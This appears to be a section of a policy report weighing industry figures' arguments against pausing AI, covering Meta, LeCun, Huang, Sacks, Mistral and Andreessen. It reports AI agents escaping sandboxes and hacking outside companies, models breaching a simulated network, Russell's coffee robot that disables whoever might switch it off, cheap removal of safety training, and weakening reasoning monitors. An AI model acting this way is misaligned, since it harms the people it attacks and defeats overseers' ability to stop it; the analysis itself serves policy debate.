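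Amodei (2026) denies the charge about open models in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on them and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had itself made an argument similar to the letter's in June, when Washington pulled one of its models.

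His denial doesn't settle how mandatory testing would affect open models. Anthropic wants safety tests required for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. If a test checked whether a model's safeguards survive after outsiders modify it, a highly capable open model might never pass, in which case the law would effectively ban it. Anthropic also wants action against industrial-scale distillation and tighter controls on chip exports to China, where many of its open competitors are based. Masnick thinks these policies together would take away whatever makes open models good.

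A company that only wanted to hold back competitors would ask for rules that burden them more than itself. Anthropic's position on open models partly fits that description, but its proposals on pacing fit it less well. The November plan targets companies at or near the frontier, so it would mostly exclude the small business models that Sacks worries about, if lawmakers kept the threshold high. The limits on recursive self-improvement and the power to stop internal training would first affect whoever is ahead, which according to Karpf is Anthropic. The company also delayed its next training run by six weeks. Sceptics can answer that an equal slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, and that a six-week delay is an easy way to look sincere.

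Sacks's argument about fixed costs also fits Meta poorly. Meta is one of the large companies that could most easily pay for evaluators and audits, so if the plan favored those companies, Zuckerberg should want it.

The people making the accusation have interests as well. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such interests mix with principle. Both groups favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competitors. One cannot judge whether such a law was good by whether bootleggers supported it.

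The worry about capture does affect who should write the rules. Some people who want regulation share it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf likewise objected to letting the industry police itself. A law written by legislators and enforced by independent officials would address their complaint.

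### Wide access and misuse

Zuckerberg's thought experiments are most convincing where both sides use the same tool on equal terms and can repair mistakes. A court has two parties and a judge, and a company can search its own code for faults and fix them before an attacker gets in. Hugging Face supports his case, because it used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities after the July hack.

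Giving attackers and defenders the same model does not make their tasks equally hard, because some defences take much longer to put in place than a software patch. Replacing an encryption standard takes years because it is built into vast numbers of devices. If a public model found a practical attack on such a standard, criminals could use the attack long before everyone had changed over. In biology, the defender may need a new vaccine, while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

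Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. He wants governments to concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and speeding up cures, and says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting later is sensible for a model that runs on a company's own servers. Amodei told a Senate committee in July 2023 that a company in control of its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. The company can't do any of these things once the weights are public.

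Anyone with the weights can also remove the safety training. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had done this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Waiting for harmful examples therefore suits closed models much better than the open ones Zuckerberg defends, because by the time an example appears, people will have copies of an open model that nobody can take back.

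But the same fact also protects honest users. When the US government blocked foreigners from Anthropic's models in June, it could not have blocked them from a model already on their own computers. Open weights are the only form of access that neither a company nor a state can take back, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal. How much misuse to accept in exchange depends mostly on what the model can do. The benefit is well worth the risk for an open model that writes decent code, but clearly not for one that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon.

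Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree less about open models than their quarrel suggests. Amodei welcomes open models that lack dangerous capabilities, and Zuckerberg said in 2025 that he would be careful about which models to release openly. Amodei wants a mandatory test to determine which models can be released this way, while Zuckerberg wants to leave more of that judgement to companies.

Wide access also does less to spread power than the August essay assumes. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) points out that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. Access would also be unequal among people who are online, because the August essay plans free versions for everyone and an auction for those who want more computing power. In Zuckerberg's courtroom example, both sides would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the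 richer side could buy much more of its time. Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, also asks how talk of a balance of power fits with Meta's spending against candidates who favour AI regulation.

### Meta's own move to closed models

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, and kept the weights closed. Meta had earlier called open source necessary for a good AI future and had criticized rivals that released closed models.

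Meta still supports open weights in principle. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* that Meta signed the July letter. In August Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", but he gave no date and didn't say how capable those models would be. The next month he told Heath, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

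A closed model can still be available to the public. Meta offers its Muse agent to the public, with a free tier, so Zuckerberg can attack labs that train models and release them to nobody without contradicting himself. But at least for Muse Spark, he has given up his stronger claim from 2024, that people need models they can run and change for themselves.

Safety may be part of the reason Meta hasn't published the weights of the model behind Muse, since the 2025 letter prepared readers for that explanation. But Meta's business has also changed. Giving Llama away cost Meta little revenue when it didn't depend on selling access to its models. It now sells a subscription to heavy users of Muse, and Zuckerberg plans to take a small cut of the purchases the agent makes. If Meta published the weights, a competitor could build a similar agent and keep that money. Muse users would lose their agent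 if Meta stopped providing it, whereas anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 in 2024 can keep running that model.

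## Why does Yann LeCun think a pause is unnecessary and harmful?

Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and Yann LeCun and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued for it until Zuckerberg agreed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. But LeCun and Zuckerberg reject a pause for different reasons. Zuckerberg thinks each company can deal with the danger by itself, while LeCun thinks language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, aren't capable enough to threaten humanity.

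### The 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng

In March 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and disagreed with its premise. In April he explained why in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. They called it "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", and VentureBeat reported that thousands of people watched.

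LeCun thought the discussion was premature. He was sure that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but he thought nobody yet had a design that could get there. He said that nobody could design seat belts before cars existed, and that it was just as early to write safety rules for a machine nobody knew how to build. Like Amodei's objection to the same letter, this argument gets weaker as models improve.

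Ng added that if human-level AI was 50 years away, a six-month pause would hardly help with the other 49 and a half. He also thought a pause would do a lot of harm by delaying useful tools for education and health care. These two arguments are in tension, because if six months is too short to matter for safety, it is also a short delay for the benefits. Ng could reply that students and patients would certainly lose something, while the gain in safety was speculative.

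In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to his readers, Ng (2023) also wrote that a pause was unworkable unless governments stepped in, and that their intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. He complained that talk of runaway AI distracted people from bias, job losses and concentrated power.

Some supporters of the letter pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments. Ng thought the biologists had been right, because an engineered virus could escape and no government could switch it off. He saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping, since it would have to outsmart billions of people, and governments could make companies shut down their servers. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were nowhere near able to outsmart billions of people. But OpenAI could still halt its own training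 afterwards, so Ng's claim that AI can be shut down has held up better than his claim about escape.

LeCun also argued that AI would not want to take over unless its designers gave it a drive to dominate. He said people have that drive because they are a social species. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made this argument in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. In the conversation with Ng, he said it was very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build a superintelligent system but not smart enough to give it good objectives.

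Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered the 2019 article in an exchange on Facebook. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets 1 point for the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is then 0.99 points. Disabling that person first would raise the expected score to 1 point, so a robot that maximizes its score will do this if it can, even without any desire for power. LeCun replied that designers would add a penalty for hurting people, but this works only for the harms they remember to penalize.

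### Products and research

LeCun told Ng that governments should regulate AI products that endanger the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but should leave research and development alone. He argued that restricting research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and recalled that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater.

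Later in the same conversation, however, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. By that description, a pause on GPT-4's successors would have mostly affected products. He seems to have cared about whether a system had reached the public, but a rule that applies only after release would have missed the July breach, which began in an internal test.

When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun said that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial caused real harm, but that nobody should ban all AI research. Cars and planes became safe this way, through corrections after things went wrong. In May 2026, when discussing jobs, he still saw "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions (Angelo, 2026).

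Under this rule, OpenAI was right to halt its training in July, and other labs could carry on. But Amodei says that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry. If so, the fault extends beyond one company's product. Fixing problems afterwards also works only if the first failure is small enough to recover from, and the dispute is about whether it will be.

### His case in 2026

LeCun now bases his argument mostly on what went wrong in July. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on 1 October, he said he wasn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent rogue agents. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked and got out because "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment for running software that might misbehave.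 He called the incidents totally preventable and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

He also thinks the warnings do harm. He told Forlini that it was "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and Altman to say AI could kill everyone, because it terrifies the public and is dreadful marketing for the industry. He blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, for "paranoia" among lab employees, and called Amodei deluded. Some employees are certainly distressed, and Forlini cites a report that staff at several labs had sought counselling or taken time off. Their distress is a real harm, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because true warnings would also frighten people.

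In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued against slowing AI development. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that AI taking over the world was science fiction because current systems weren't smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, and that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. He also argued that because AI improves gradually in many separate fields, a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over everyone.

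LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has reportedly raised $1 billion on the belief that language models will reach a limit (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He would lose a great deal if that belief were wrong. But he held it years before he had a company to fund, and he also has a commercial reason to favor a slowdown aimed at the largest language models, since it would give AMI Labs time to catch up.

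### What he thinks language models lack

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is and then choosing one. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun set out three limits of this approach:

1. It doesn't carry over well to the physical world. There are finitely many words, so a model can give each of them a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, most of whose details are unpredictable anyway.
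2. A pure language model can't properly plan, because it has no world model with which to work out what its actions would lead to.
3. Companies improve models by training them on experts' answers, but there is no end to the questions people can ask. A model that looked brilliant can suddenly fail on an unfamiliar version of a simple one.

A world model takes the current situation and an imagined action and predicts what comes next:

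next state = f(current state, action)

With such a model, a machine can predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun wants to build this model with what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns a video or other input into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable details. A second network predicts the next description. Physicists similarly calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking every molecule. The main difficulty is that the encoder can give every input the same description, which makes prediction easy but useless.

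LeCun connects this to safety. In Seoul he asked how anyone could be sure that a system would act safely if it couldn't predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). In an April lecture he said that almost none of today's agents can do this and that "it might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). So he does see a danger that current agents will cause accidents through clumsiness, which is hard to reconcile with having zero concerns about agents that hacked two companies.

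His own design puts the safeguards into the planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed machines that choose actions by minimizing a cost, part of which the designers fix in advance. In later talks he called the fixed safety terms guardrails. In simplified form, the machine looks for the plan with the lowest total of

cost of missing the goal + cost of breaking guardrails

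A robot carrying a knife to the table, for example, would get a large penalty for any plan that it predicts will bring the blade near a person. This has an advantage over training a chatbot to refuse, because the robot checks the expected result of each plan before it acts.

But the guardrails depend on the world model's predictions. Suppose a machine compares a million plans, 1% of them would break a guardrail, and the world model wrongly predicts that one in a thousand of those is safe. Then 10 harmful plans will look safe. If breaking the rule is a shortcut, those 10 will score among the best, and the machine will tend to pick one of them. A machine that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find such mistakes.

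LeCun's account of the July hacking makes the same problem look worse. If the agents did exactly what people asked, then capable engineers at a leading lab gave them an objective that led them to hack strangers. In 2023, LeCun thought that kind of failure was very unlikely.

### How his forecasts have turned out

LeCun has been predicting the limits of language models for years, and several of his predictions are now old enough to check.

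| When | What LeCun said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | GPT-4 answered questions like this correctly in March 2023 |
| March 2023 | Models that write one word at a time are doomed, because their errors accumulate | AI systems now produce long proofs that computers can check |
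| April 2023 | Language models can't really plan | OpenAI's agents worked together to break into outside companies in July 2026 |
| September 2024 | Human-level AI could take 20 years or more | Still open |

The 2023 prediction about errors used the formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ for the chance that an answer of *n* words is right, where *e* is the chance that the model goes wrong at each word. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never detect a mistake and go back to fix it. Newer models do go back and revise, and they can check their work by running a program or a proof checker.

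Six days after LeCun spoke in Seoul, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A single wrong step invalidates a proof, so his formula implies that models should do worst on long proofs.

LeCun explained this in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that models can invent new things in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results automatically. He also told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure language models. Both points are reasonable and may be enough to defend his theory. They give less support to his case against a pause, because a pause would apply to whatever the labs are training, whether or not it is a pure language model.

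LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is 20 or more years away, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *'AI 4dae Cheonwang' Yan LeCun*, has not been proven wrong. Neither has his narrower claim, made at the United Nations, that it won't arrive in the next two or three years. But he has underestimated language models several times, so he should not be certain about what they will do next.

### Software is a large exception

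Even if current AI is inventive only in mathematics and software, hacking is done with software, so an agent doesn't need physical skills like loading a dishwasher to break into a bank. In November 2025, eight months before the July breach, LeCun dismissed Anthropic's warning about a large AI-driven cyberattack and accused companies like it of stoking fear with questionable studies, according to The Decoder.

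LeCun said at the United Nations that self-improvement barely applies outside mathematics and code, but AI research consists largely of both. "Pacing the Frontier" warns about exactly this kind of系统, one that improves at writing AI software. He could reply that writing code faster isn't the same as having ideas, and he thinks human-level AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, automated research will speed up experiments and then stall, but nobody knows yet whether that will happen.

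A model that only reproduces existing knowledge can still be dangerous, for example by giving someone the recipe for a known pathogen. LeCun thinks people greatly overstate this risk, and he relies on fine-tuning to stop models from giving dangerous answers. But his third criticism of language models, that training never covers all the questions people might ask, also applies to safety training. Safety training is even weaker for the open models he champions, because anyone who has the weights can remove it cheaply.

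LeCun's doubts about AI in the physical world still look sound. He pointed out in Seoul that robots can't do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that there are no "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted the robots with systems that prove theorems and pass professional exams. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Yet in November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. If LeCun is right about the gap between AI's physical and intellectual abilities, AI will be slower to replace plumbers or run factories by itself. But that gap gives much less protection against harm done through computers,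 or by people whom an AI helps or deceives.

### Gradual progress and jet engines

Other researchers dispute LeCun's prediction that AI research will progress gradually. In September, 22 of them published a paper through a University of Cambridge programme on what would happen if automated AI research set off an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. They warned that in an extreme case such an explosion could sideline or wipe out humanity, according to a South Korean news report (김, 2026, *AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다*).

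If gradual progress keeps people safe, LeCun has a reason to want rules that keep it gradual. Amodei has proposed such a rule, under which labs would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The rule would do little harm if LeCun is right about the speed of progress, because labs would rarely run into the limit, but it would matter a lot if he is wrong.

He also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. That comparison depends on the standards, which aviation regulators don't leave to each manufacturer. In the United States, a company needs official permission to fly even an experimental aircraft, because a prototype can crash into bystanders. By the same logic, a regulator should have some say over the internal testing of AI agents. In 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes,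 and most kept it out of service for well over a year. That was a pause for one product, which LeCun's 2023 rule allows.

### If the accidents were preventable

The claim that better engineering would have prevented the July breach is only a partial argument against slowing down, but it does count against an indefinite ban. If the problem is a badly built sandbox, a company can fix it and continue without waiting for a scientific consensus on superintelligence.

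But the labs didn't prevent it. LeCun himself says many of them don't understand cybersecurity, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week. A company shouldn't put a more capable agent in a sandbox until it can build a secure one. This is an argument for a conditional pause, which ends when the engineering is good enough. Whether the pause has to cover the whole industry depends on whether competing labs will take the time to do that engineering without being forced to, and the July breach suggests at least one did not.

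A sandbox also has to work every time. If we apply LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a sandbox that holds on 99.9% of runs has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without an escape. As with language models, this calculation overstates the risk if engineers find and repair the holes as they go. But the agents are getting better at finding holes. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately left a way in. The lack of safeguards and active defenders made the test easier, as did a setup error that gave the models extra access.

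Engineers have other defences, such as monitoring what a model writes while it reasons. Financial News (2026) reported a warning in September that this monitoring is gradually becoming less effective as models become more advanced.

### Bengio and Hinton disagree

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and he is now the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. Bengio signed the 2023 letter and opposed LeCun that June in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he answered the claim that human-level AI is far away by arguing that its timing is uncertain and that governments should start preparing anyway, because laws and treaties take so long.

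In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He called autonomous agents the central threat, because they can breach computer systems and manipulate people, and wanted guardrails like those for nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio regards these agents as an early case of a tool that its makers can't direct, while LeCun blames poor security around the tool.

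Hinton replied to LeCun by name in 2023, writing that anyone who thinks the risk of an AI takeover is minuscule must be giving great weight to their own opinion and almost none to equally qualified experts who disagree. This is a good objection to "zero concerns", though it doesn't show that LeCun is wrong about AI. Someone who thought LeCun was 90% likely to be right would still see a 10% chance that he is wrong about something irreversible, and most people would give something up for some protection against that.

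In November 2026, Hinton warned of an "AI Chernobyl" that year or the next, in which agents or hackers cripple power and finance (진, 2026, *'AI 대부' 제프리 힌턴 "AI, 개발하지 않았더라면 인류에게 더 나았을지도*). He also called for independent licensing modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. LeCun had named drugs in 2023 as something governments rightly regulate, so the two are closer on regulating released products than their rhetoric suggests.

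LeCun also has support from outside the AI companies. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at France's national computing institute, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He thinks it is harmful for such ideas to dominate public debate. Jordan does not sell a rival chatbot, so his agreement makes it harder to attribute LeCun's view to business interests.

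### Did he speak for Meta?

While LeCun worked at Meta, his opposition to a pause suited the company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and giving its models away. But he gave his scientific opinions as his own, and he didn't set company policy. He won the argument over Llama 2 but lost others. He told his United Nations audience that he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in a worldwide project to train an open model, and that it "didn't quite fly". By 2025 Meta was drawing his research laboratory into short-term work on its language models, and there was talk of restricting what its scientists could publish.

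By then Meta had also rejected LeCun's central premise. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, and he hired Alexandr Wang to build it. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traced LeCun's quarrel with Meta to this disagreement over whether larger language models will lead to superintelligence. While Meta promises investors and users superintelligence, it therefore can't defend its current position by saying the technology is too limited to be dangerous.

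Wang has argued against a pause on different grounds. In March 2025, when he still ran Scale AI, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. The paper rejects a moratorium because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger one, and because nobody could verify that each side had stopped. It expected rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to dominance, and it assumes that advanced AI could be dangerous enough to justify this. Wang wrote it before he joined Meta, so it isn't company policy.

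In July 2026, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking for tools to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they don't want a pause.

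## What have Nvidia's chief executive and other industry figures said against a pause?

On 15 September 2026, at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce in San Francisco, Jensen Huang told companies to make products as fast as they can but to "take a pause" whenever something feels out of control (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). Many headlines left out the advice to pause. Huang accepts a unilateral pause, as Zuckerberg does, but rejects a slowdown that would cover companies whose products are under control.

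### Safety as engineering

虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the conference, describes Huang as treating safety as an engineering problem. He argues that a company with an unreliable system should fix it before releasing it, and that if it doesn't, the market and existing product-liability law will punish it. He therefore sees no need for new laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him as calling the supposed conflict between speed and safe products "a false choice".

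Nvidia's own history shows how this is meant to work. In 2024 its engineers found a design flaw in Blackwell, its new generation of AI chips, that made too many of the chips unusable. Nvidia changed the design, shipped the chips some months late and remained the market leader, and no other chipmaker had to stop. But a faulty chip in a factory can't hurt anyone outside, and Nvidia had a reliable way to tell good chips from bad ones. AI developers have no comparably reliable test for whether a model will behave well once it has real opportunities to misbehave.

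Huang is right that speed and safety often go together. A lab with good monitoring finds faults earlier and wastes less time on them. But he also advises pausing when something is out of control, which implies that the two sometimes conflict, since a company that pauses is slower than one that doesn't. Whether a company will pause in that situation depends on how much it could lose to its rivals, which his argument leaves out.

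Like LeCun's 2023 rule, Huang's rule about releasing products does not cover harm that happens before release. In *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, Kelly (2026) attributed the recent alarm to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents escaped test environments and breached other companies.

Huang addressed testing a week later, in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. If labs had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. This goes further than anything Amodei proposes. Huang evidently thinks labs can contain their experiments, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether that is true. Outsiders could investigate this factual question if they had access to the labs, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would. Without such evaluators, the people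 running an experiment also decide whether it is under control.

Huang also told Klein that AI companies have "agency" and rejected the idea that the American public was pushing them to launch untested products. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to apply the many laws they already have. He is right that nobody forces a lab to release anything, but labs mostly complain of pressure from one another, which he didn't address.

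At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, Huang said lawmakers should regulate products and not treat AI like social media, according to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is consistent with his opposition to new laws if he means that the agencies that already oversee cars and medicines should also oversee the AI in them. That approach is sensible for a driverless car or a diagnostic program, but no existing agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that a lab is still testing.

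### Zero per cent

On 18 September Huang told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%, and that companies should develop it at full speed whatever others do. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that his position had hardened, because he had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The headline dates that remark to August, but Huang made it at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September and said much the same at Dreamforce the next day. He more likely held both views all along and stressed different ones on different occasions.

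Huang's figure of zero is harder to defend. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026), he considers predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. No accepted scientific method exists for calculating such a probability, but that is as much a reason to distrust 0% as 10%. His figure also covers only the chance that the world ends by 2030. Someone could accept it and still expect the damage to computer networks that Amodei forecasts for the next 6 to 12 months, or a catastrophe in 2035.

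Nvidia has more to lose from a slowdown than almost any other company. Ingham puts its value at $5 trillion, and most of its income comes from chips for training and running AI. 虎嗅网 noted that Huang sees no upper limit to investment in computing infrastructure and could hardly tolerate customers using up chips more slowly. A slowdown might cost Nvidia less than this suggests, since labs also need chips to serve customers and do safety research, but its investors would surely dislike it. Nvidia also has a reason to support a slowdown, because it now owns Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive eleven days later, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026).

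### Huang and Amodei since 2025

The two men had been quarrelling for more than a year. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang responded at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 11 June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and said companies that want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. At the end of July, on the *Big Technology* podcast, Amodei called that description of his views "the most outrageous lie" and denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI.

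Huang's and Amodei's companies do business together, even though Huang attacks Anthropic's opinions and Amodei wants to slow the AI industry. In November 2025 Nvidia, the industry's largest supplier, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use Nvidia's chips.

In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, Huang complained about respected people who spread stories about the end of the world, though he didn't name Amodei. He argued that such talk discourages people from investing in AI, including in the work that makes it safer and more useful. The worry is reasonable in principle, since a company with little money can't afford much testing. But investors still bought a huge amount of shares in November from Anthropic, the company that warns most loudly. Huang and Amodei also disagree about selling chips to China.

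### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, an investor and presidential adviser, responded to Amodei's essay in September by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down and should "go ahead", without demanding regulation first. His firm, Craft Ventures, backs technology start-ups, many of which build on AI models and would gain little from more expensive or slower ones.

This reply is effective against anyone who uses the lack of a law as an excuse. A company that believes its next model might be catastrophic shouldn't train it just because a rival would. Sam Altman, who supports a slowdown, made nearly the same point at Dreamforce when he called it dangerous for a lab to say it will slow down only if its competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone ahead with a slowdown to some extent, OpenAI by pausing its training and Anthropic by putting off its next large training run.

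But Sacks, in telling labs to go ahead, addressed only what a company can do by itself. Amodei also wants companies to agree on standards and limits, and for that they need the government's permission, or at least its promise not to prosecute. He asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law, according to Ingham. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already held weeks of private talks, which included the idea of a permanent industry safety body. By late September, TechSpot noted, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were facing an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs called self-serving.

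The reply also doesn't address whether a slowdown would be good, so someone could accept all of it and still conclude that Congress should pass the waiver.

### Mistral won't slow down

Among the heads of other companies that build language models, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral has rejected a pause most plainly. He told CNBC in late September that Mistral would not slow down, and that the American debate over safety had been "a cover for the negligence" of his rivals (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

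On 9 October, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported that Mensch said a technological leap would let Mistral draw level with the American giants within months. He also played down apocalyptic risks. As with Meta, whether a slowdown would hurt Mistral depends on whether it applied only to the leading companies.

Mensch, like LeCun, blames the July breach on careless work and argues that careful companies shouldn't be penalized for it. He is partly right, since a speed limit for everyone does penalize a company with good security. But customers and governments can't tell from outside which companies are careful, and every chief executive will claim that theirs is. If negligence is the problem, there is a good case for outside inspection, including of Mistral. Mistral adds little to the danger at the frontier while it is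 behind, but if it catches up, as Mensch forecasts, it will be testing agents as capable as those that escaped from OpenAI.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, has a narrower objection to joint standards set by the leading labs, which he called "a cartel by any other name". His complaint is about who would write the rules, and it doesn't commit him to opposing a pause that a government ordered or that a single lab chose. Cohere has an interest in the matter too, since it sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers. *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* (Riehl, 2026) describes a rush of enquiries when Washington restricted a competitor in June.

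The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, also rejected the slowdown. He had bet against Nvidia's shares in 2025, so his view is hard to explain by the same financial interest as Huang's. One of his objections, as listed by Slashdot, was that language models aren't artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models, and the damage would have been the same whatever anyone called them.

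### What a delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, unlike these men, relied mainly on the argument that delay itself kills people. He co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies, including Mistral, and earns more if they grow quickly. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted a patient AI tutor for every child, faster scientific discovery and much faster economic growth, and wanted companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

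Delay can certainly kill. In *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022), Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or more than a million a month. Holding them back for a few months out of general caution would have been a disaster.

Supporters of a slowdown also agree that AI's benefits could be enormous. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. About 60 million people die each year. If medicine developed with AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, a six-month delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. Anyone who wants a pause should be able to explain why its benefits would outweigh those deaths.

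It is less clear that a six-month pause on new models would delay such medicine by six months. If Amodei is right that companies use only 5% or 10% of what existing models could do for them, the benefits could grow ten- or twentyfold before anyone needed a better model. Andreessen's manifesto lists car crashes among the causes of death AI could reduce, and driverless taxis could keep spreading during a pause on training larger language models.

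Medicine has other bottlenecks. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. Trials, manufacturing and approval took until December, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

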